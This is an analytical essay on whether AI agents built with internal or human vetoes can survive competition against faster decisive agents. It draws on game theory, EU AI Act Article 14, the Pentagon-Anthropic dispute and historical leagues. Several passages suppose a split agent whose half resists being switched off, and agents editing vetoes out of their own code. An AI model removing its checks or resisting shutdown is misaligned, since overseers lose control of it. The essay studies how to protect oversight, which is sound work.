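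The conflict goes away if Alice and Bob can compensate each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* considers members who share a resource that both value linearly, and who have enough of it to compensate each other for any choice. The Nash solution then maximizes the total gain and divides it equally. In the table, B has a total of 5 and A has 4, so the agent chooses B and each member gets 2.5. With the chance of a windfall, the totals are 7.5 and 7, so it still chooses B. Subagents that can trade computing time or money would therefore have less reason to care whether their successor adds or multiplies their gains.

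### Merging by training

A developer can merge a team without asking its members. In distillation, the developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another model or of a whole team. The single model is usually cheaper to run and doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

Whether the new model learns the vetoes depends on which of the team's outputs the developer trains it on. If the training data consists of finished tasks, it leaves out the cases in which a reviewer blocked an action and the team did nothing, so the model learns how the team acts but not when it refuses to act. If the developer includes the refusals, the model might learn to stop in similar situations. But stopping would be a learned habit, which later training could weaken if stopping reduced the model's reward.

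Distillation doesn't have to satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. The subagents don't negotiate weights, and the resulting model may not have a consistent utility function. Distillation also avoids the problems of lying and backing out, because the subagents don't choose whether to merge. For teams of AI models, it therefore seems a more likely route to merging than a bargain, at least while developers control the training.

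### When two agents do better than one

If parties can't agree on how a shared AI system should behave, Critch expects them to get separate ones. That could mean quarrels between domestic robots in a household, or an arms race between states. The subagents of a composite face a similar choice between merging and splitting.

Suppose Alice and Bob earn 100 from each joint project and share it equally, while separate projects would earn them 45 each. Vetoes stall a fraction q of the joint projects, and a stalled project earns nothing, so each member expects 50 × (1 − q) per joint project. If vetoes stall more than 10% of the projects, this is less than 45, and both prefer to split.

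Alice and Bob may stay together longer if one of them has more to lose from a split. Suppose Alice could earn 45 alone, Bob could earn only 30, and vetoes stall 20% of the joint projects. An equal share is then worth 40, so Alice wants to leave. But together they still expect 80 per project, compared with 75 apart. Bob could offer Alice 46 and keep 34, and both would be better off than if they split. If each could earn 45 alone, no division of the 80 would satisfy them both.

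Splitting may also cost something. If setting up separately costs each member 30, and vetoes stall 20% of joint projects, each member gains 5 per project by leaving and needs six projects to recover the 30.

A merged agent would do better than either arrangement because it would never stall and so would earn the full 100. But if Alice thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the merged agent will end up ignoring her, she expects less than 45 from merging and would rather split. In this example, members would want to split only if they disagree too often to keep their vetoes and trust each other too little to merge.

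### What a copy leaves behind

When an agent splits, its code, weights and stored memories are easy for anyone with access to copy, but many of the other things it needs are harder to duplicate. Two copies on the same hardware have to share computing time. If the agent's account holds $1,000, both copies may have the password, but there is still only $1,000. Customers' contracts are with the company that supplies the agent, and that company or the agent's user usually owns the accounts, so a copy doesn't gain a second set of customers or any legal standing of its own.

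Copying a composite with two members, Alice and Bob, produces two composites that each contain both members. If the members are separate models, somebody has to remove Bob from one copy and Alice from the other to split them, which may take only a few changes to the program. If the preference gap is in a single model's weights, there may be no members to separate, and a developer would have to train two new models with different preferences.

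These limits make splitting less likely while people control the hardware and the accounts. They also mean the members have to agree on who gets what, and either can veto the division. One member might still leave without permission if it could take enough resources with it.

### Exit and the Ethereum split

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation. Members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A veto is a powerful form of voice. The threat to leave can make others listen, but easy exit can also weaken voice, because the most effective critics may leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because its most demanding customers had switched to them and no longer pressed it to improve. If a composite AI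 agent could split easily, the subagent most willing to object might likewise leave early, and the rest would carry on without its objections.

The cryptocurrency Ethereum split in this way in 2016. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. Most of the community wanted to return the money by changing Ethereum's records. A minority thought nobody should alter the records, even to undo a theft. In July the majority adopted new software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. The minority kept running the old version, which became Ethereum Classic.

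Neither side of the Ethereum split needed the other's consent. The split duplicated the records, so anyone who owned ether beforehand had the same number of coins on both systems. But the computers that processed transactions had to be divided between the two systems, and developers had to choose where to work. Most joined the majority's system, and coins on the old system were worth far less. The shared history also meant that a payment signed for one system could sometimes be repeated on the other. Two copies of an AI agent with the same passwords could have much the same problem.

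The minority kept the rule it cared about, but only on its own system. The same would happen if a composite agent split because one subagent kept vetoing any attempt to avoid being switched off. That subagent's half would still obey the off switch, but the other half would be left without a subagent to veto resistance. Both subagents might be satisfied, but the people who had relied on the veto would now have to deal with an agent that it didn't bind.

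## How institutions can protect a veto-based agent

People who depend on an agent's veto can use institutions to protect it, rather than relying on developers, customers or the agent's own parts to preserve it. A legislature can require the same veto in every competing agent. Courts can make owners pay for the harm their agents do. An outside backer can keep a slow agent running whatever it earns. An organisation's rules can let veto holders block any attempt to abolish the veto.

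### Rules, liability and guarantees

Requiring a veto everywhere removes the variation that selection needs. If the law had required all 200 agents at developers A and B to be veto-based, both terms of the Price equation would be zero, because growth can't be correlated with a trait that never varies. The developers would still compete, and might weaken the veto to do so, since a law that requires a reviewer may not specify how strict the reviewer has to be.

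Liability leaves the choice of design to the owner. In the earlier example, a bad action costs the customer 5 and outsiders 25, and the customer prefers an agent with one checker to an agent with three vetoes. If courts made the customer pay at least 28% of the outsiders' losses, the customer would prefer the three vetoes. If the customer could also buy an agent whose three checkers decide by majority, that share would have to be about 78%. Moderate liability can therefore make agents safer without preserving their vetoes. Liability is also limited by what the owner can pay. A company worth $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage will pay at most 1% of it.

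An outside guarantee protects a slow agent without restricting its competitors. A government could pay to keep 100 veto-based agents at work in its hospitals, even if faster ones were cheaper. These agents would survive but become less common relative to others. If 100 decisive agents elsewhere grew by 20% each round, there would be 619 after ten rounds, and the veto-based share would have fallen from half to 14%. That share may be enough if the guarantee covers the jobs where mistakes do the most harm, and if the government keeps paying.

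### A veto over removing the veto

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, of which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent. Under the UN Charter, a decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. The Charter also protects this veto. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, then ratification by two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, including all five permanent Council members. France could therefore block an amendment abolishing its veto by refusing to ratify it, even if the other 192 states supported the change.

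The Charter has still been amended under this rule. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and Britain and the United States abstained, but by 1965 all five permanent members had ratified it. Neither this amendment nor any later one has weakened their vetoes.

Other states have looked for ways around the veto instead. In 1950 the General Assembly adopted a procedure for recommending action, including the use of force, when disagreement among the permanent members blocks the Council. The UN used it in 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly can only recommend, so the procedure is a weak substitute for a decision by the Council.

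An AI agent could have a similar rule if a subagent's veto also covered changes to the voting rule. But no higher authority can rewrite the Charter over the permanent members' objections, whereas a developer can retrain a model or delete its voting rule without consulting any subagent. To bind the developer, someone outside the agent has to hold the veto over rule changes. For example, a contract could require an independent auditor to approve any release that removes a reviewer. However, a mistaken auditor could also prevent the developer from fixing a reviewer that keeps blocking harmless actions.

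### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring every competitor to have a veto, though it gives the veto to a person rather than the agent. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent at an ordinary software company would usually fall outside both groups.

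Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state, according to the wording reprinted by the German firm DATUREX GmbH. The safe state matters when an agent is halfway through a job. If it has deleted a hospital's old patient records but not yet written the new ones, stopping at once could be worse than letting it finish.

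A stop button is the weaker kind of human veto, and it fails if the agent circumvents it. Article 14 doesn't prescribe how to prevent that, so a supplier might train a preference gap into the model, put a switch outside the model, or rely on a written instruction, as long as the method works.

Article 14 requires consent in advance only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, the same error rate as the checkers in the earlier illustration had with bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 9% of false matches, but if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%. Checking separately stops one person from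 deferring to the other, but the same blurred photograph could still mislead both.

The requirement is less strict than it first appears. Recital 73 of the Act's explanatory preamble, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The article also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where a second check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exemption could be large.

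None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for systems embedded in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Companies that follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the law, so the standards may largely determine how much oversight counts as effective.

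Article 14 does not require an agent's subagents to agree with one another. A supplier could satisfy it with a fully decisive agent that has a good stop button. The Act's other provisions discussed here and the other rules in this section do not require more.

A compulsory human check could help protect vetoes among subagents by making their slowness matter less. Suppose a decisive agent takes 5 seconds to reach a decision and a committee of subagents takes 35. Without the check, the committee takes seven times as long. If a person has to spend ten minutes checking either decision, the totals are 605 and 635 seconds, a difference of about 5%. But a supplier might decide that the internal vetoes are no longer worth having if a person checks everything.

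### A buyer that punished restrictions

Governments are also customers, and a large enough customer can push against a veto. The clearest example is the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised these concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

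After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts and subcontracts, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a model whose maker builds in limits. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted that such limits had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic had told the department to call it in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. That arrangement would give the supplier something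 close to a veto over individual operations, though the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. It had no way to alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and the two disputed limits were contract terms it couldn't enforce technically. One problem the government cited arose at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix it. The company also said the government was punishing it for its opinions. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that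 a dissatisfied government could simply not buy the model.

Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
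| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the Pentagon had ample reason to doubt whether Claude would work as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

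Anthropic's win in California doesn't cancel the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court the two designations are distinct actions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant one, because that court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

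Even a complete victory in court would give Anthropic's restrictions only limited protection, because courts can stop a buyer from punishing a company but can't make the buyer return. Lin wrote that nobody disputes the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier.

The dispute is only loosely relevant to how developers design agents. Claude isn't a committee of subagents, and the two limits in dispute were promises in a contract. The Pentagon objected to a supplier holding a veto, but it may still want vetoes for its own officers. It didn't choose a fast agent over a slow one. The dispute was also unusually political, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary customer would behave.

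The designation shows how much pressure one buyer can apply. Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in lost business, and other developers may take that into account when they decide which limits to keep. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply beyond the contract, because the court treated restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as part of the risk. A government could make the same complaint about a preference gap in a model's weights, which would be even harder to inspect than a written rule.

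### When the rules compete too

Institutions that protect vetoes also face competition. A company can move to a country that doesn't require vetoes, and governments that want AI companies can offer lighter rules. Companies that stay can comply nominally by having a person approve everything. Selection would then favour the jurisdictions and kinds of compliance that interfere least with fast agents.

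Relocating gives suppliers only a limited escape from regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* points out that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market, so a supplier that moves from Paris to Singapore still has to comply if it wants European customers.

But a supplier might sell two versions. If the veto is a reviewing model in the code around an agent, the supplier can switch it on for Europe and off everywhere else at almost no cost. A preference gap in the weights would require a separate training run, so the supplier has more reason to sell the same model everywhere. European rules are therefore more likely to spread abroad when they affect how developers train a model than when they affect a setting. The rules also can't prevent a European company from losing business to a foreign rival that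 uses faster agents in its own country.

The Digital Omnibus partly supports the worry about lighter rules, because it delayed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months. Selection could have a large effect in that time. If decisive and veto-based agents began in equal numbers, and the decisive ones grew by 20% each quarter while the number of veto-based ones stayed the same, the veto-based share would fall from 50% to 29% in five quarters. But the National Law Review warns against reading the amendment as a broad pause in regulation, and a legal deadline can reverse a trend in a way that selection can't, because it applies to every supplier at once, however common the banned design has become. By the time the deadline arrives, though, many companies may depend on faster systems and press for another delay.

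States could remove AI companies' incentive to relocate by agreeing to the same rule in a treaty. But each state would have to consent, and one that hoped to attract these companies could gain by staying out. An agreement among a few of the countries where most developers and computing power are located could still achieve much without the rest.

Approval without scrutiny is harder to prevent because it leaves the same record as careful approval. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all its requests, and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands the company had planted. Telling people that they may rely too much on a system, as Article 14 requires, won't necessarily make them more attentive. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that oversight depends on the overseer having enough AI literacy, training and authority to notice when something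 is wrong and question it.

A regulator could test for this by planting errors, as Anthropic did. A reviewer as inattentive as the paid testers would catch about three of 20 planted errors, while one with an 80% catch rate would catch 16. Even a test this small could tell them apart. Article 14 doesn't call for such tests, but the coming technical standards could. Lawmakers could also ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions, since Claude Code users rejected whole plans far more often than single commands.

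## How far the record of states and firms carries over to AI

Nobody has yet observed veto-based AI agents competing with decisive ones over many generations. But states and firms have competed for centuries, and some could act only with their members' consent. Political scientists have studied why territorial states overtook leagues of cities in Europe, and sociologists have studied whether organisations adapt or get replaced.

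### Why the Hanseatic League declined

By the early fourteenth century, Europe had three new kinds of political organisation that profited from long-distance trade: territorial states such as France and England, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of cities. By about 1650 the leagues and city-states had fallen behind the territorial states. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt 1994) uses the Hanseatic League to explain why the leagues declined. The League was an association of 160 to 200 trading towns in northern Europe, with no sovereign and no borders.

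Kings were better at raising money for war because they could make trade cheaper by imposing common rules. French kings cut the number of mints from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century. The Hanseatic towns never agreed on a currency, and they manipulated their different weights and measures to their own advantage. Some were also slow to help when the league went to war.

Other governments found the league hard to deal with. It negotiated treaties as a whole, but each town decided whether to ratify them. In 1437 the Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, and the league still insisted that England owed those towns the treaty's benefits. In the following century, the league refused to give English negotiators a list of its member towns when they asked for one. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes of the Holy Roman Empire refused to recognise the league,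 though Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck could take part as separate cities.

Meanwhile, members were leaving. Some towns accepted the protection of a territorial ruler, and others became small states. German princes copied the laws and administration of larger states.

Spruyt finds no military defeat that ended the Hansa, so conquest explains less of its decline than one might expect. He concedes that the league would have been difficult to exclude in its prime, so the refusal at Westphalia may have been a result of the decline as much as a cause. Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, offer another explanation for the success of territorial states. In their model, rulers respect one another's borders because competing less for subjects lets them keep taxes high, much as companies in a cartel keep prices high. A form of organisation can then become universal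 because it suits those in charge, even if it isn't the most efficient.

The Hansa is also a poor example of a veto. A Prussian town could stay out of a treaty but couldn't stop Lübeck from joining it, whereas John's veto also stops David from acting. The league's treaties were unreliable because nobody could bind its members, but a committee that acts only by unanimous consent signs only what every member has agreed to. Opting out also made the league easier to divide. A Danish king once claimed that certain privileges belonged to one group of towns and not to the Prussians, although the agreement covered everyone, and the Prussians wrongly concluded that the other towns had made a separate deal.

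Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) describes a closer parallel. The Swabian League, an alliance of cities in southern Germany, couldn't manoeuvre in battle without the consent of some forty commissioners representing the cities. Partly for this reason, it lost to a smaller force of lords at Döffingen in 1388. But even this case is ambiguous, because a league of southern German cities had beaten both a count and the emperor's forces eleven years earlier.

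### How long small states lasted

Abramson mainly examines a different belief about selection, that war eliminated Europe's small states. He used historical maps to trace the borders of every European state from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if no foreign power occupied it, it could collect taxes, and it didn't share a ruler with another territory. For example, he counted the County of Nassau as two states after two brothers divided it in 1255.

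The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for that increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790.

Abramson then estimated that larger states were more likely to disappear. Among states that had already lasted a century, one larger than three-quarters of the others was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one larger than only a quarter. He found no sign that this changed when artillery and large armies made war more expensive.

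He attributes the survival of small states to rich towns, which could hire soldiers and resist kings. But towns might also have grown because they were independent. To separate the two effects, he used changes in climate. Temperatures that suited wheat allowed an area to feed more townspeople, and he argues that they had no other effect on how many states formed there. He estimated that doubling the urban population of a 10,000-square-kilometre area added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

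These results count against the idea that competition always favours size, but they provide little evidence about vetoes. Abramson treats the members of a league as separate states, so Lübeck counts as a survivor whether or not the Hansa survived. A small state run by one prince could also be decisive.

*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) combined Abramson's border data with records of wars from 1490 to 1790. It found that war was strongly linked to the expansion of the great powers, but found little support for the idea that conquest eliminated the other states. The two studies differ on how much war mattered, but both are compatible with a Europe in which a few states grew enormously while most stayed small.

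### Organisations that change by replacement

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations are slow to change themselves, so a population of them changes mainly as old ones close and new ones open. An industry could move from committees to single managers without any company changing how it made decisions.

*Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) sets out the argument that selection favours organisations that resist change. Modern societies favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure day after day, and a structure that reproduces itself well is hard to alter. Older organisations should therefore be both more rigid and less likely to fail, and most of the studies it reviews did find that new organisations fail more often. Later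 researchers gave more weight to changes that existing organisations make.

Hidden differences between firms could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of 100 new firms are weak, with a 50% chance of closing each year, and the other half are strong, with a 10% chance. In the first year, 30% of the firms close. By the third year, the rate has fallen to about 19% because most of the weak firms have closed, even though no firm has become safer. Hannan tried to allow for such differences and still found that failure became less likely with age.

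The same field suggests how a slower type of organisation might survive. When a few large generalists dominate the centre of a market, specialists can do well at the edges, where customers want something different. Singh and Lumsden thought the evidence supported this idea but wanted it tested more widely. By analogy, veto-based agents might last in hospitals or banks while faster agents took over ordinary office work.

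### Vetoes that failed and vetoes that helped

Better-known cases support different conclusions. From the seventeenth century, a single deputy in Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Poland abolished this *liberum veto* in 1791, but its neighbours had already taken some of its territory, and they took the rest by 1795.

NATO also needs the consent of every member, and it has grown from 12 countries in 1949 to 32. Sweden waited almost two years for all the existing members to approve its entry.

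English monarchs who needed Parliament's consent could borrow cheaply, so their wars cost less than France's. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, whose work Spruyt cites, argued that lenders trusted a ruler who couldn't change the terms of a loan alone.

Worker cooperatives, whose members usually vote on major decisions, are rare. But researchers have often found that they survive at least as well as conventional firms, so they may be rare because people seldom start them.

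England's Parliament could stop the king from breaking a promise, but the Hansa couldn't stop its towns from breaking theirs. What happens during a deadlock also matters. Poland's neighbours could exploit its paralysis, but NATO's members keep their own armies and can act separately when they can't agree.

### States, firms and software compared

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on how similar the competitions are. The most obvious difference is the pace of replacement. European states with at least one city survived less than a century on average, according to *The entrepreneurial state* in Works in Progress, while AI products often last months. The table's entries for AI are rough judgements about present systems.

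| | States | Firms | AI products | Self-modifying agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Hundreds in Europe, but few leagues | Millions | Many products, few underlying models | A few experiments, with many copies in each |
| Independence | Low, because neighbours fight and trade | Moderate | Low where products share a model | Very low, because copies share an ancestor |
| Turnover | Decades or centuries | Years or decades | Months | Hours or days |
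| Inheritance | Institutions persist, but states seldom have offspring | Routines persist, but firms seldom have offspring | Near-perfect copies of code and weights | Near-perfect copies with deliberate edits |
| Imitation | Slow | Faster, for practices that rivals can see | Fast for visible features, slow for hidden ones | Immediate, if the agent can read the other's code |
| Foresight | Rulers plan, but seldom for centuries | Managers plan for years | Developers test before release | Agents can test a change before keeping it |
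| What losing means | Conquest, absorption or exclusion | Bankruptcy or takeover | Lost sales or withdrawal, with the weights still on file | A deleted rule or a discarded copy, which somebody may restore |

AI products come closer than states or firms to the standard case of natural selection on one of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions, the accuracy of copying, but developers still choose what to copy.

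### Which lessons carry over

The defeat at Döffingen carries over to contests in which agents race each other. Software subagents can vote in seconds, but their rivals also run at software speed. A committee that takes seven times as long as its rival to decide will still take seven times as long if both become a thousand times faster. Slowness is less of a disadvantage than it was in the battle when something else sets the pace, such as a customer who reads the agent's reports once a day. Losing also matters less, since an agent that loses one bid can bid again tomorrow.

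The long survival of small states doesn't carry over to AI, and anyone who relied on it would overestimate how long vetoes would last. The leagues took about 350 years to fall behind, roughly four times the average life of a state with a city. If an AI product lasts six months, four lifetimes is two years. This calculation assumes that each replacement weakens vetoes as much as it weakened leagues, and nobody knows whether that's true, but it shows why a decline that was slow among states could be fast in software.

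Exclusion by others carries over well to AI agents, and it could happen much faster. The princes at Westphalia had to agree on whom to recognise, whereas a company that runs a marketplace for agents could in a day remove every agent that takes more than two seconds to answer. It could also admit only agents with a particular veto, so the power to exclude doesn't inherently favour decisive agents.

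Spruyt's point about promises applies to the Hansa, whose members could opt out, but not to an agent whose subagents hold vetoes. An agent that needs every subagent's consent may take longer to sign a contract, but any subagent could also block an attempt to break it. The Hansa's record would therefore lead us to underestimate how attractive a veto-based agent might be as a business partner. This advantage depends on the other side being able to verify the veto, as England's lenders could when Parliament met in public view. Nobody can yet verify a veto that takes the form of a preference gap in a model's weights.

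Hannan and Freeman's argument applies to only some vetoes. Many preference gaps would probably disappear only when a new model replaced the old one, which is close to what Hannan and Freeman expected of organisations. But a supplier can remove a reviewing model from every customer's agent with one update. Anthropic changed how its coding agent handles approvals without another firm having to replace it. Vetoes of this kind can disappear faster than the record of firms suggests, and a supplier could also restore them faster.

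The disadvantage of being new barely applies to copies of an agent, because a new copy starts with everything in the original's weights, while a new employee has to learn the job. New suppliers may still face this disadvantage, because customers take time to trust an unfamiliar company.

Specialists probably have less room in AI than in older industries. A small brewery survives partly because a large one can't easily make beer the same way. A large AI supplier might serve hospitals by switching on a reviewer for them, then switch it off if they lost interest. The veto could survive in such a niche without any company's business depending on it.

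The historical record is least useful for predicting self-modification. Poland voted to abolish its own veto, but a single decision by a country under threat from three neighbours is very weak evidence about an agent that can test a change on a copy of itself. The record doesn't show whether states would be more or less willing than software to give up their vetoes.

### Counting the failures

Historical cases can also mislead because people remember the winners. Abramson warns that studying only the great powers makes size look like the reason states survived, because it leaves out the small states that also survived.

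Suppose 100 decisive companies and 100 committee-run companies enter a market. Ten of the decisive companies become giants and the other 90 fail. Fifty of the committee-run companies survive but stay small. Someone who studied only the giants would find no committee-run companies and might conclude that they can't compete, even though they were five times as likely to survive.

The study would still be right about market share, since decisive companies have about 95% of the market if each giant does 100 times as much business as a small company. Abramson's figures follow a similar pattern, in which the typical state shrank while the average size grew. For AI, the share of work may matter more than the number of products. If veto-based agents were half of all products but took only 5% of the actions, their vetoes would protect very little.

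The bias can also make vetoes look better than they are. NATO and the Security Council are familiar because they still exist. The League of Nations also required unanimity for most decisions, and it dissolved in 1946. Counting only surviving bodies would exaggerate how well unanimity works, just as counting only empires would make it look unworkable. Some of the survivors were also just lucky, as Alchian warned about firms.

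### Separating the veto from everything else

Even a complete list of failures wouldn't show what caused them. The Hansa lacked a common ruler, borders, a shared currency and reliable treaties, all at the same time. Spruyt also mentions new trade routes, better ocean-going ships and the migration of herring. *Competition and Institutions* points to the Dutch, whose city of Amsterdam never belonged to the league and was the centre of the Baltic grain trade by the end of the fifteenth century. With so few leagues to compare, nobody can estimate how much each factor contributed.

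It is also hard to tell how much the veto contributed to Poland's fall. Poland had a weak central government and strong neighbours, and foreign powers bribed deputies to use the veto. If parliament had decided by majority, it might have raised a larger army, but Poland might still have fallen.

People who distrust each other are the most likely to insist on a veto, and a group full of distrust might fail under any rule. Anyone comparing groups with and without vetoes would then mistake the effects of distrust for effects of the veto. They could also give the veto too much credit, because a rich and secure alliance can withstand the delay of waiting for everyone to agree, and its success may have little to do with its voting rule.

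The people who adopted vetoes in the past always had reasons, so it is hard to separate the effects of a veto from the effects of those reasons. Abramson could use the weather to deal with a similar problem, because kings didn't choose the temperature, but there is no obvious historical equivalent for vetoes. AI developers don't need one, because they can assign vetoes to agents at random.

### Evidence from AI itself

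A supplier could make two versions of the same agent, one with a veto and one without, and assign customers to them at random. The two groups of customers would be alike on average, so a difference in sales or damage would come from the veto. Historians of the Hansa cannot run such an experiment. The supplier would have to keep a record of each customer's original assignment even if the customer switched versions, because switching is part of what the experiment measures.

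Comparing rival companies' products would take many more cases. Suppose 50% of decisive products are still on sale after a year, and 40% of veto-based ones. Researchers would need about 390 products of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to track each product from its launch, or the sample would leave out those that failed early.

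Samples of this size would provide less information than they seem to if products share models. If the 390 products in each group ran on ten models, and the outcomes of products on the same model had a correlation of only 0.1, each group would provide about as much information as 80 independent products. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing veto-based and decisive products that run on the same model.

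EU law may provide a natural experiment. From December 2027, it will require human oversight of agents that screen job applicants, but generally not of agents that do similar work screening sales enquiries. If use of the two kinds of agent had been growing at similar rates until then, a gap that opened after the deadline would suggest how compulsory oversight affects demand. This would be evidence about human vetoes, not about vetoes among subagents.

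For self-modifying agents, researchers need to know how often edits remove code for no particular reason. In the experiment with marked code, which offers a baseline, 12% of edits removed a table even when a comment explained it. If about 12% of edits also removed a veto with a similar comment, that would be no evidence that agents were trying to get rid of it. A rate of 40% would be much more suggestive, especially if it appeared in many separate runs and not just among the descendants of one agent.

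Developers hold the records that would be hardest to replace. Suppose a company builds ten veto-based prototypes, nine fail its speed tests, and it releases the tenth. Outsiders don't know about the nine failures, so when they see one veto-based product that is nearly as fast as its rivals, they conclude that vetoes barely slow agents down.

A log of every veto's removal, with the date and who or what removed it, would show where the pressure to remove vetoes was coming from. If 100 agents started with a veto, and developers took it out of 60 before release, customers switched it off in 20, and the agents themselves edited it out of 2, then developers would have made most of the removals. Researchers would still have to interview the developers to find out whether they removed the veto because they disliked it or because they expected customers to dislike it.
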